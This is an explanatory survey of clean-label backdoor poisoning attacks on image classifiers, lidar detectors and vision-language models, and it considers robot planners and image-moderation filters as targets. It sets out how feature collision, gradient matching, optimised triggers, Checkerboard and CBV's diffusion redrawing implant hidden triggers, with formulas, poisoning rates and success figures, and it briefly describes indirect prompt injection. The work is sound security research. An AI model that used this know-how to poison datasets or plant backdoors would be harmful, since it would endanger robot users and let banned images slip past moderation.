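# Clean-label backdoor attacks on vision-language models in robot manipulation and image moderation

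## What is a clean-label backdoor, and where would it sit in a robot or an image filter?

A clean-label backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters some of the training images but keeps their labels correct, and someone else then trains the model on them. The trained model works normally until a particular pattern appears in its input, then gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. Researchers first developed the attack against image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and produce text, have a much wider range of uses. Some plan the steps of a robot arm, and others can judge whether an uploaded picture breaks a platform's rules.

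### Poisoning, triggers and labels

Data poisoning means altering part of a model's training data to change what the model learns. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owner can usually see in ordinary accuracy figures, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trained model shows only when a trigger is present, and the trigger can be a pattern, an object or a phrase. Backdoors are harder to spot because ordinary test images do not contain the trigger.

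The label is the output that a training example teaches. Suppose an attacker wants an image classifier to answer "bird" whenever a small pattern appears in the picture. In the oldest method, a dirty-label attack that Gu and colleagues introduced in 2017, the attacker adds the pattern to photographs of trucks and cats and changes their labels to "bird". The pattern is the only thing in those photographs that goes with the label, so the model learns to associate the two. It then classifies a picture of a ship with the pattern as "bird". The weakness of this method is that anyone who opens the files can see trucks labeled "bird". In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) caught several such pictures by running a crude automatic filter and inspecting the images it ranked as most suspicious.

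Their alternative starts from real photographs of birds. The attacker adds the pattern and also alters the bird slightly, so that the model has more trouble recognising it and relies on the pattern instead. A person still sees a bird with the label "bird". After training, the model again classifies the ship with the pattern as "bird". Turner and colleagues call an attack label-consistent if every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a person, even if the picture has changed a good deal. Most later papers use the term "clean-label".

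An attacker may keep the labels clean to avoid notice or because they have no control over them. NIST defines clean-label attacks by this lack of control and gives an example from malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software supplies the label. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that can change the labels. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the usual explanation: the content of each example already fits its label, so the model can learn to predict the label without relying much on the trigger.

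### The parts of a vision-language model

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The encoder typically cuts the image into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a vector. The connector converts these vectors into a form the language model can process alongside words. The language model produces the answer one piece of text at a time.

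Qwen3-VL, an openly available family of models, follows this plan closely. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes its connector as a small two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single "visual token", which enters the language model much as a word would. For video, the system puts a written timestamp before each group of frames, so the language model receives the frames in sequence with their times.

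The vectors place every image in a feature space, a numerical representation in which inputs the model treats as similar lie close together. A person checking a dataset looks at pixels, but the later parts of the model use positions in feature space, so images that look alike to the person can be far apart in that space, and vice versa. Clean-label attacks exploit this mismatch. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes them as acting on the model's representation of the image and leaving the label text unchanged.

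Few organisations could build such a model from scratch. The Qwen team first trained the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then the whole model on roughly a trillion, and then on more than a trillion more in two further stages. Most users instead fine-tune a finished model, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples from their own field. Fine-tuning can bring large gains. *DreamPlan* (2026) reports improvements of 15 to 40 percentage points over the untuned model on robot tasks with rope and other soft objects, although that system learned by reinforcement from simulated video rather than from a borrowed dataset.

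Training on other people's data is still common because data is expensive to collect and curate. In 2019, Turner and colleagues described training on examples from varied and often untrusted sources as normal practice, and robot recordings take more effort to collect than photographs. In *CBV*, a clean-label attack on VLMs, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset in a public repository, has no access to the victim's computers, and does not know which model the victim will train.

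### What a label is when the output is not a category

A label can be as simple as "bird", but in image captioning it is a sentence, and in visual question answering it is an answer. Guo and colleagues aimed to make a VLM write "dog" when a picture containing the trigger shows people. A dirty-label attacker could pair a photograph of people at a dinner table with a caption about dogs at a dinner table, but a reader would notice the mismatch immediately. A clean-label attacker can change only the images, not the captions.

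For a robot, the training example is usually a demonstration, which is a recording of a task with the camera frames and the actions taken. The label may be the recorded movements or a written plan, depending on which model is learning. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses both kinds of label in one system. A small VLM learns to turn a general instruction into the detailed instructions from LanguageTable, a public dataset, and a second model learns to produce movements eight steps at a time.

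It is harder to check whether a human would call the label correct here than in the bird example. Anyone can compare a caption with a photograph, but people can't judge a column of arm positions by looking at it. They have to replay the run and watch whether the arm did what the instruction asked. A person may not have written the plans, either. *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild* (2026) describes an automated pipeline in which a VLM derives training examples for planning from videos of robots at work.

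In image moderation, the label is a verdict on whether a picture is allowed. The clearest published illustration concerns text. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* gives the hypothetical example of a tweet full of hate speech that a dirty-label attack has labeled "no hate speech". The image equivalent would be a plainly violent picture marked as allowed. A clean-label attacker would have to use correctly labeled pictures, such as harmless photographs marked as allowed, and plant the backdoor by altering their pixels.

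### From camera to movement

*VLAMotor* (2026) gives the example instruction "move the cup next to the laptop on the desk". A VLM planner receives the instruction with images or video of the desk and returns steps in plain language: pick up the cup, move it to the space beside the laptop, put it down. In *VP-VLA* (2026), the planner first writes an ordered list of such subtasks. As the robot works, the planner uses the camera view and the state of the gripper to check whether the current subtask is finished, then identifies the object and destination for the next one. Other software turns each step into motion. Such systems use video both as training data and as the live view from which the planner judges progress.

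A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. The difference lies in the output, as *Physical AI* (2026) explains: a planner selects skills or proposes subgoals, whereas a VLA generates the actions. The usual recipe, according to *FoveaVLA* (2026), takes a pretrained VLM, adds a component that produces actions, and trains the result to imitate demonstrations. In symbols the model is a policy

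$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

where $o_t$ stands for the camera images and the robot's own state at time $t$, $\ell$ for the instruction, and $A_t$ for a short run of future actions. The controller can carry out the first few of these and then ask the model again. Some VLAs divide the range of possible movements into bins and predict them as if they were words, while others generate a smooth trajectory, as *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) describes.

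Many current systems combine the two designs. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, writes the combination as a product of two policies, an upper and a lower one. The upper model reads the instruction and all the images so far, then issues an intermediate command, such as "pick up the cup". The lower model turns that command, the current image and the robot's state into movements, without receiving the original instruction. If a backdoor in the upper model changed "pick up the cup" to "pick up the knife", the lower model could work correctly and still do what the attacker wanted. This is an inference from the structure, and designs vary. The lower model trained on LanguageTable also receives the original instruction, so a false command would at least conflict with something in its input. A backdoor inside a single VLA would leave no written intermediate command for anyone to read.

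In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that data poisoning is poorly suited to attacking manipulators built from separate modules: a language model for planning, a VLM that locates objects, and a set of ready-made motions such as grasping and placing. The VLMs in these robots differ too much for one poisoning method to work on them all, and many of the robots call a commercial model over the internet, so an attacker cannot reach the training data. The second reason is stronger, but it holds only as long as the provider's own data has not been poisoned. It does not apply to a laboratory that fine-tunes its own planner or VLA on downloaded recordings, which makes such a laboratory the natural target for a clean-label attack on a robot.

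### From picture to verdict

A moderation model judges whether an image breaks a content policy. If the model is a VLM, the service can send it the image with the written policy, such as a paragraph defining graphic violence, and ask for a decision. The encoder and connector turn the image into visual tokens. The language model processes these together with the policy and writes "allowed" or "violates", sometimes with the rule that applies. Simpler moderation models have no language part and return a score for each content category, which the service compares with a threshold. In both designs, other software uses the result to publish the image, block it or send it to a human reviewer.

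A backdoor in an image filter would change "violates" to "allowed" whenever the trigger was present. A person standing next to a robot may see it reach for the wrong object, but a wrongly approved picture appears on the site like any other. Guo and colleagues mention automated content moderation as one area where attacks like theirs could do harm, but their experiments concern captions and answers to questions about pictures.

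### Three numbers

Researchers use three measurements to describe a backdoor. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean performance is how well the model does its intended task when no trigger is present.

Suppose an attacker has altered 500 of the 10,000 captioned photographs in a fine-tuning set, a poisoning rate of 5%. Testers show the trained model 200 new photographs of people with the trigger added, and it captions 168 of them as dogs, so the attack success rate is 84%. On 1,000 questions about ordinary pictures, the model scores 76.5%, while a model trained on the unaltered data scores 78%. An owner who never trained a model on the unaltered data would have no score to compare with the 76.5%.

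Details of the counting can flatter an attack. Turner and colleagues define success only over inputs that do not already belong to the target category:

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here $T(x)$ is the input with the trigger added, $f$ is the model and $y$ is the true label. Guo and colleagues count a success when the target word appears in the output, so a photograph of someone walking a dog would count unless the testers had removed it. For robots, Wang and colleagues count a success only when the robot carries out the actions the attacker specified. A robot that merely drops the cup has failed at its task but does not meet that standard, so a study that counts every task failure as a successful attack is using a weaker one.

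### Attacks that leave training alone

Two other attacks can look the same as a backdoor from outside. An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified, often invisibly, so that a trained model gets it wrong. It exploits weaknesses the model already has, so nobody needs to have planted a backdoor. The second attack is an instruction hidden in the scene, such as a printed note in the camera's view that a VLM follows as a command. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts the text in material the model will process instead of entering it as a user.

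NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, since the attacker must first get poisoned examples into the training set and later present the trigger to the model. However, an attacker who can change the training code or the model itself does not need to poison any data. Wang and colleagues, for example, insert a tampered module between a robot's planner and its vision model and leave the training data of both unchanged. Their attack shows that a triggered robot can misbehave in the physical world, but it is not evidence that correctly labelled data could make one do so.

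## How can a correctly labelled image teach a model the wrong thing?

Training an image classifier adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the labels on a set of photographs. The training data doesn't show which part of a picture the label refers to, so the classifier can learn to predict "dog" from any feature that helps, such as the shape of the ears or a small pattern in the corner. A model that relies on the pattern has learned a shortcut, meaning that it gets the training examples right for a reason that does not hold elsewhere.

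A clean-label attack makes the model more likely to rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues did this by making the birds in their photographs harder to recognise. Another method alters a picture of a dog so that the model's internal features for it match those for a triggered picture of a person, and the model learns to answer "dog" for both.

### A toy example

Suppose a model recognises dogs by adding up two kinds of evidence:

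$$\text{score} = \text{dog evidence} + w \times \text{trigger evidence}$$

The model has to learn the weight $w$. It outputs "dog" when the score is above 0.5, and training pushes the score toward 1 on every picture labelled "dog" and toward 0 on every other picture. An ordinary photograph of a dog has dog evidence 1 and trigger evidence 0, so it already scores 1, and an ordinary photograph of a person already scores 0. Neither photograph affects $w$, because neither contains the trigger.

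The attacker now alters some photographs of dogs so that their dog evidence falls to 0.2, although viewers still see a dog, and adds the trigger, which gives trigger evidence of 1. Fitting these pictures to their correct label requires $0.2 + w = 1$, so $w = 0.8$. A photograph of a person with the trigger then scores 0.8, and the model answers "dog". A photograph of a person without the trigger still scores 0 and an ordinary photograph of a dog still scores 1, so clean performance does not change.

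If the attacker adds the trigger but leaves the dog unchanged, the dog evidence stays at 1, so the fit gives the trigger a weight of $w = 0$ and the attack fails. In a dirty-label attack, the training picture shows a person with the trigger but is labelled "dog". The picture contains no dog evidence, so the fit gives $w = 1$.

Real networks have millions of parameters and learn during training which features to use as evidence. They can learn a backdoor alongside the intended task because, as *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) argues, a sufficiently expressive model can learn the relationships in the clean data and the backdoor data together.

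Turner and colleagues looked for the shortcut by tracking the training loss, which measures how far a model's outputs are from the labels, on their poisoned images. With the trigger in place, the loss was about as low as on clean images and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training. The model was classifying these images correctly by relying on the trigger and had hardly learned to recognise the altered objects. When they poisoned every training image in one category, the model failed on ordinary test images from that category because those images had no trigger.

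### Making the object harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues first added a trigger to correctly labelled pictures and changed nothing else, which is the $w = 0$ case in the toy model. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories. Even when they poisoned 1,250 pictures, a quarter of the target category, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten categories.

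They then tried two ways of weakening the ordinary evidence. One used an image-generating network to blend a picture slightly towards another category. The other made small pixel changes of the kind used in adversarial examples. With these pixel changes, 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set) raised the attack success rate above 50% for half of the categories. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at its usual level.

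The pixel changes worked better than the blending, probably because they train the model to follow the trigger against contrary evidence. An adversarially altered picture of a dog contains features of some other category, which the model has to learn to override. A blended picture is blurry and contains little evidence of any kind, so the model may learn to use the trigger only when it has nothing else to go on. That would make the trigger less effective on a sharp photograph of a person, which contains plenty of other evidence.

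Suppose a clear photograph of a person counts against "dog", with dog evidence of −0.4. With $w = 0.8$, the triggered person scores only 0.4 and the attack fails. If the poisoned dogs had dog evidence of −0.2, the fit would give $w = 1.2$, and the triggered person would score 0.8. Turner and colleagues found some support for this account by adding random noise to the poisoned pictures. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it, presumably because heavy noise wipes out contrary evidence as well.

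In most of these experiments, the attacker knows the victim's type of network and training procedure and has access to similar data. The attacker does not need the victim's own model, because pixel changes computed on one network often work on another. The trigger must appear in the training images, however. The researchers could make it fainter there and still use a fully visible trigger on the finished model, but they then had to poison about 300 images instead of 75. Anyone who knew what to look for could still have found the fainter trigger in the data.

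### Hiding the trigger: feature collision

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, removed the trigger from the training data altogether. Their method searches for an image that looks like one thing to a person and like another to the network. In general form, the objective is

$$\min_{z}\ \|f(z)-f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z-t\|_\infty<\varepsilon$$

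Here $z$ is the poisoned image, $t$ is an ordinary photograph from the target category, such as a dog, and $\tilde{s}$ is a photograph from the source category, such as a person, with the trigger added. The function $f$ is the part of the network that turns an image into features, so $f(z)$ is the poisoned image's position in feature space. The optimisation minimises the squared distance between that position and the position of the triggered photograph of a person. The constraint keeps every pixel of the poisoned image within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of its value in the original dog photograph.

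The poisoned image looks like the dog photograph and is correctly labelled "dog", but its features are close to those of a person with the trigger. This overlap is called a feature collision. Training on the image teaches the model to label that part of feature space "dog". When the attacker later shows the model a new photograph of a person with the trigger, its features fall nearby, so the model labels it "dog" too. The model still classifies ordinary photographs of people correctly because their features lie elsewhere. To make the attack work on new photographs, Saha and colleagues spread their poisoned images over the features of many triggered pictures instead of copying one.

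The attack was tested on pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones in the target category. An unpoisoned classifier recognised 98.7% of the source images correctly even with the trigger on them. The poisoned classifier recognised 43.7% of them, while its accuracy on ordinary images was 98.2%. With only two categories, every misclassified source image was assigned to the target category, so the attack success rate was about 56%. The task was harder with 1,000 categories, where the success rate was 36% with 400 poisoned images and 63% with 1,000.

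The attacker needs to know $f$, and $f$ must not change much afterwards. In the main experiments by Saha and colleagues, the victim took a pretrained network that the attacker also had and retrained only its last layer. When the victim retrained three layers instead, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50% to 65%, so the attack was weaker. The collision exists only in the feature space for which the attacker computed it, and further training changes that space.

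### Imitating a mislabelled example: gradient matching

A model trained from scratch has no fixed feature space to target, so *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) targets the learning process instead. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a direction determined by its gradient. In the toy example, a picture of a person with the trigger, falsely labelled "dog", pushes $w$ upwards. The attacker uses gradient matching to search for small changes to correctly labelled dog pictures that push the parameters the same way.

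The quantity to minimise is

$$1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{adv}}\|}$$

where $g_{\text{train}}$ is the average gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels, and $g_{\text{adv}}$ is the gradient that would teach the model to give the attacker's answer to triggered images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, which brings the whole expression to 0. If the match is good, the model changes much as it would have done after seeing dirty-label examples, although the dataset contains neither a false label nor a visible trigger.

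This is an approximation, because calculating exactly how the model will behave at the end of training, which is what the attacker wants to know, would mean tracing the effect of every pixel change through the whole training run. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the victim's model learns from the poisoned data and its parameters change. Souri and colleagues therefore retrained a surrogate, a stand-in for the victim's model, while crafting the poisoned images, and they chose images with a large influence on training. In one comparison, these two steps together raised the success rate from 34% to 85%.

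That 85% success rate came from poisoning 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, or 1%. With only 50 poisoned images, the rate fell to 25%. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave a success rate of 41% to 44%, depending on the network. When the surrogate had a different design from the victim's network, average success on CIFAR-10 dropped to 30%, and computing the poison on several other designs at once raised it to 54%. Souri and colleagues also report that success varied widely between pairs of categories, from nearly complete to very little.

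Souri and colleagues ran the two earlier attacks under the same conditions, on networks trained from scratch. Feature collision averaged 4.1%, as expected without a known feature space. The label-consistent attack averaged only 3.7%, far below what Turner and colleagues had measured. Most of that difference probably comes from a stricter visibility limit. Souri and colleagues limited every pixel change, including the trigger, so they had to fade the label-consistent attack's trigger. Their comparison doesn't overturn the earlier results, but it shows that the label-consistent attack fails when it has to be nearly invisible.

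### Choosing a trigger the model already half recognises

In the attacks described so far, the trigger is an arbitrary patch or pattern that the model does not associate with any category before training. *Narcissus* (2023) optimises the trigger instead. *MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) adapts this method to another kind of sensor, creating a trigger that brings out the cues a model uses to recognise the target category. If the target category is "dog", for example, the trigger contains some of the features the model uses to recognise dogs, so poisoning strengthens an association the model already tends to make. The attacker computes the trigger on a surrogate model and needs only limited information about the victim model.

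A trigger of this kind might partly fool an unpoisoned model, in which case it is working as an adversarial example. To attribute the result to a backdoor, researchers need to test the same trigger on an unpoisoned model and compare the results.

*Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Zhao et al., 2020) extended clean-label attacks to models that name the action in a video clip. A clip's many frames give a model much more to learn from than a single photograph does, so the model is less likely to rely on a small arbitrary pattern. The attack combined an optimised trigger with changes to the correctly labelled clips that made their normal content harder to use. This is evidence that the shortcut principle holds for video, but the model's output was one category per clip, not a plan or a series of movements.

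### Why correct labels usually weaken an attack

A dirty-label attacker can put the desired association directly into the data by choosing the labels. Parsons and Li note that without control of the labels, the attacker has to rely on the model to learn the association implicitly. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the original dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 poisoned images made it very effective. With correct labels, an attack using the same number of images needed additional pixel changes, and its success rate passed 50% in only half of the categories.

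Besides competition from the real object, a label-consistent attack has a mismatch between training and use. A dirty-label example shows the model what the attacker will show it later, a person with the trigger. In a label-consistent attack, the model sees the trigger only on dogs, so the association has to carry over to people.

Correct labels also limit how many images an attacker can poison, because most of these methods work only on pictures from the target category, which may be a small part of the dataset. Souri and colleagues showed that gradient matching can use images from any category, but at the same 1% poisoning rate the success rate fell from 85% to 42%. Tripling the number of poisoned images raised it to 67%.

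Even so, clean-label attacks are not always weaker. With 400 poisoned images in a two-category test, Saha and colleagues cut accuracy on triggered images to 21.4%, compared with 22.3% for the dirty-label attack. Their attacker knew which network the victim would build on and computed the poison for it. More generally, an attacker can make up for correct labels with better knowledge of the victim, more computation or more poisoned images.

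### Checkerboard: a trigger that needs no training data

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, claim that an attacker can make a trigger without a surrogate model, optimisation or any images. Their trigger is a single fixed pattern that they derive mathematically. The attacker still needs some images from the target category to add the pattern to.

In a set of poisoned images, the dogs differ from one picture to the next, but the trigger is always the same. The trigger should be easy to learn if it also stands out from the way natural pictures vary. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness. Yang and colleagues express this regularity as a simple statistical model and work out which faint pattern departs from it most.

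On CIFAR-10, poisoning 20 of the 50,000 training images (0.04%) produced an attack success rate of 95.7% with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. Poisoning a single image produced a rate of 74%. Clean models shown the trigger gave the target answer at most 5.2% of the time, so nearly all of the effect came from the poisoning.

These results do not fit the toy example very well. The attack leaves the dog evidence almost intact, which should keep $w$ close to 0. But the toy model stops learning once the score reaches 1, while the usual classifier loss keeps rewarding greater confidence in the correct answer, so a perfectly consistent cue can gain weight even on pictures the model already gets right. This explanation is plausible, but the mathematics in *Checkerboard* does not prove it. The proof shows that the pattern is the most distinctive one under the stated assumptions about images.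 Yang and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are needed to show whether a network will learn it.

The experiments show that the choice of pattern matters a great deal. Under identical conditions, random noise of the same strength reached only 0.6%. A pattern computed from the entire training set reached 93.5%, slightly less than the pattern that needed no data.

On larger images, even a very low poisoning rate can mean altering much of the target category. With 100 ImageNet categories, the attack reached a success rate of 84% at a poisoning rate of 0.4%, which meant altering 520 of the 1,300 pictures in the target category, or 40%. Transformers, the type of network behind most current VLMs, were harder to poison when trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images produced success rates of 50% and 36% on the two transformers tested. Pretrained networks were more vulnerable, with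 success rates between 79% and 85% on three that were fine-tuned on the 100 ImageNet categories. All of these models were classifiers.

In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues tested Checkerboard against earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, giving every method the same 20 poisoned images. Most of the earlier attacks scored below 11%, with *Narcissus* at 0.5% and the gradient-matching attack at 0.7%. But Souri and colleagues had normally used 500 images and allowed larger pixel changes. The comparison supports the claim that Checkerboard needs unusually little poisoning, though it does not show that the older attacks don't work.

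The fine detail that makes the pattern distinctive also makes the attack vulnerable to blurring. Strongly blurring the input images reduced the success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to 10–13% on the ImageNet categories. A coarser version of the pattern, used with five times as many poisoned images, brought the success rate on blurred CIFAR-10 images back up to 51–71%, but lost some of the advantage that sets the attack apart, which is that it needs few poisoned images.

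### Mirage: beyond photographs

The shortcut principle also works on data other than images. Parsons and Li applied it to lidar, which uses a laser to measure distances and records a scene as a cloud of points. Self-driving cars use detectors that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists in these clouds. Parsons and Li's attack, Mirage, adds a compact cluster of points to some of the cars in the training data, which are still correctly labelled "car". Later, the attacker adds the same cluster to a pedestrian or cyclist.

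The attack altered 16 of 3,260 training scenes, a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The main detector then reported a car in place of an average of 73% of the triggered pedestrians and cyclists. When Parsons and Li repeated the experiment with a cluster of the same size but with randomly placed points, the figure was 42%. With either cluster, the detector missed nearly every triggered pedestrian and cyclist, so optimising the trigger mainly affected whether it reported a car or nothing. Both detectors had trained on poisoned data, so the gap between 42% and 73% measures the effect of optimisation, not of poisoning.

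The attack worked less well on a second detector with a different design, even though Parsons and Li raised the poisoning rate to 10% and relaxed the test for success. The optimised trigger produced a false car in 47.5% of cases, and the random one in 56.5%. When they counted only detections in which the model was reasonably confident, the optimised trigger did better, succeeding in 25.5% of cases compared with 8% for the random one.

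These figures come from one training run per condition, and software added the points to existing recordings, so nobody has tested a real object on a road. The poisoning's effect on ordinary performance is also unclear. The main detector scored 57.5 on unaltered scenes, 6.1 points below the published model before the extra training. Parsons and Li attribute almost all of the loss to the extra training, because the detector poisoned with random clusters lost slightly more. Separating the effect of the poisoning from that of the extra training would require a third detector, given the same extra training on clean data.

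## Does clean-label poisoning work on vision-language models?

An image classifier chooses one answer from a fixed list, so an attacker only has to change that choice. A VLM writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image, the instruction and the words already written. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that compares backdoor attacks on VLMs, writes the probability of a whole answer as

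$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

where $I$ is the image, $x$ is the instruction, $y_t$ is the piece of text at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the answers in the training set as probable as possible. Every piece counts, so in a caption of ten pieces the word "dog" supplies only one of the ten terms that the model learns from.

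Suppose an attacker takes a photograph correctly captioned "a dog asleep on a red sofa" and alters it so that its features resemble those of a person with the trigger. The attacker wants the model to connect those features with the word "dog". But the same features also have to account for "asleep", "red" and "sofa", and the language model can predict some of those words from earlier ones with little use of the image. A method that only moves an image from one category to another in feature space doesn't help the model fit the rest of the caption.

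Guo and colleagues give a similar reason why older clean-label methods fail on VLMs. They argue that these methods transfer information about the category, which is enough for a classifier, but lose the richer content a caption describes. They tried five of the methods on VLMs, including feature collision, gradient matching and *Narcissus*, and success rates ranged from 5% to 15%. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for example by comparing long captions with one-word answers.

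### Redrawing part of the picture

CBV, which Guo and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has the same aim as feature collision. Older methods adjust a photograph's pixels within a tight limit, but CBV makes its poisoned pictures by redrawing part of the photograph with a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in many small steps.

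In the person-to-dog attack, the photograph to be redrawn presumably shows a dog and has a caption that says so, because the model can't learn to write "dog" from captions that don't mention dogs. The attacker has a second photograph, of a person, with the trigger added. The attacker partly covers the dog photograph with noise and uses the generator to remove it, steering each step towards the features of the triggered photograph. The attacker has no access to the victim's model, so they measure those features with CLIP, a public model that places images and text in the same feature space. The attacker can also use CLIP to steer towards a written description of the triggered photograph, which Guo and colleagues call text guidance.

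CBV's generator redraws only the region that matters most for recognising the object and leaves the background unchanged. Older methods leave a faint speckle that can be visible against a plain wall or sky. CBV doesn't require every pixel to stay close to the original, so the redrawn object can look visibly different as long as it looks natural and still fits the caption.

Guo and colleagues use a short derivation to argue that steering gradually builds the triggered picture's features into the new image. The derivation relies on an approximation about how noise affects images with and without the trigger. It does not cover whether a VLM trained on the new images will acquire a backdoor, so the case for CBV depends on the experiments.

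### Success rates at 5% poisoning

Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data for four openly available VLMs, then showed each model new pictures of people with the trigger added and counted how often the caption mentioned a dog. For comparison, they ran the five older clean-label methods and five attacks that they class as dirty-label. The second group includes Shadowcast, which has its own column because its classification is disputed.

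| Model | CBV | Five older clean-label methods | Shadowcast | Four other dirty-label attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 86% | 7–12% | 58% | 92–95% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 84% | 7–12% | 57% | 89–94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 84% | 7–12% | 57% | 89–94% |
| InstructBLIP | 88% | 10–15% | 56% | 88–95% |

The results for visual question answering were similar. CBV succeeded on 84% to 86% of triggered pictures, the older clean-label methods on 5% to 14%, and the four dirty-label attacks on 88% to 94%. *BackdoorVLM* reports that two of those four, TrojVLM and BadToken, also change the training procedure, so they give the attacker more power than false captions alone.

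The success rate depended heavily on how much data the attacker poisoned. On LLaVA, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned, and nearly 80% with 4%. Guo and colleagues settled on 5% because higher rates did more damage to the model's ordinary performance. CBV takes about 29 seconds to alter each image, so a single machine could poison 5% of a 100,000-image dataset in about 40 hours. The older methods took three minutes or more per image.

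Removing text guidance lowered the success rate from 86% to 74% on LLaVA and from 84% to 72% on MiniGPT-v2. This fits the idea that poisoning a VLM takes more than category-level features, because a description of the triggered picture covers the scene as well as the object. However, the reporting is careless, because the table is supposed to cover question answering, but its success rates with guidance match the captioning results to the second decimal place.

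CBV's trigger is a faint pattern, computed with CLIP, that disturbs the match between almost any picture and its description. Such a trigger might also affect an unpoisoned model, and Guo and colleagues give no success rate for that case. The omission is probably not serious, because the pattern isn't designed to suggest dogs in particular, and an ordinary patch used in its place still succeeded 78% of the time in captioning.

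### What the success rate leaves out

Any answer containing the word "dog" counts as a success, so the rate does not show whether the person has disappeared from the caption or whether the rest of the sentence still fits the picture. Guo and colleagues claim that the backdoor swaps one concept for another and leaves the rest of the caption largely intact. One of their examples supports this claim, with a girl wading in coastal waters becoming a dog paddling in the same waters beside the same island. In another, a woman laughing as she leans on a kitchen counter becomes a dog in red clothes lying on a table. That caption keeps some form of the woman's shirt but changes her posture and omits the counter.

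The loose count could also inflate the low scores. Some of the 7% to 15% for the older methods may come from photographs of people that also contain dogs, in which case those attacks had almost no effect.

Ordinary performance fell in every case. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about clean pictures dropped from 78.21% to 74.86%, and its score on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely captions match human-written ones, fell by about 8%. Qwen2.5-VL lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Guo and colleagues describe this as nearly no degradation, but their figures are too noisy to confirm or refute the claim. When they used different public models to choose the region to redraw, the success rate on LLaVA barely changed, yet its clean accuracy ranged from 70.2% to 76.7%. After the failed attacks, it ranged from 70.0% to 78.2%. The tables have no error bars, so there is no way to tell how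 much of LLaVA's 3.35-point loss the poison caused.

The comparison with older methods may also be a little unfair. Guo and colleagues applied the same limit on pixel changes and the same number of optimisation steps to all of them, although each was developed with its own settings. Better tuning might have raised the older methods' scores, but only a large increase could have changed the ranking.

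In an additional test on LLaVA, Guo and colleagues replaced cars with jellyfish, pianos with cacti and apples with swans, and captioning success stayed between 84% and 88%. To teach the model the word "jellyfish" without changing any captions, an attacker needs pictures whose captions already mention jellyfish. Everyday photograph collections contain few of these, and Guo and colleagues do not explain how they found enough to make up 5% of the training data. They may have added pictures from elsewhere, which would be realistic for an attacker who publishes a whole dataset, but not for one who can only alter the images in an existing collection.

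All four victim models are small by current standards, and three date from 2023. None of the experiments involves content moderation or a robot. No published study appears to have tested clean-label poisoning on both robot manipulation and toxic-image filtering, so any claim that one attack works in both settings is an inference from results like these.

### Is Shadowcast a clean-label attack?

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, poisoned VLMs with pictures that match their captions. One of their attacks makes a model mistake a car's engine warning light for its low-fuel light. The attacker makes small pixel changes to a photograph of a low-fuel light until a VLM's vision encoder gives it features close to those of an engine warning light. The caption describes a low-fuel light, which is what a person sees. After training on such pairs, the model associates the features of an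 engine warning light with text about low fuel.

To write each caption, the attacker has one model describe the photograph and a second rewrite the description to stress the target concept. Xu and colleagues call the attack clean-label because every picture fits its text, but Guo and colleagues class it as dirty-label because the attacker has to write new text and cannot just change the pictures in existing picture-caption pairs.

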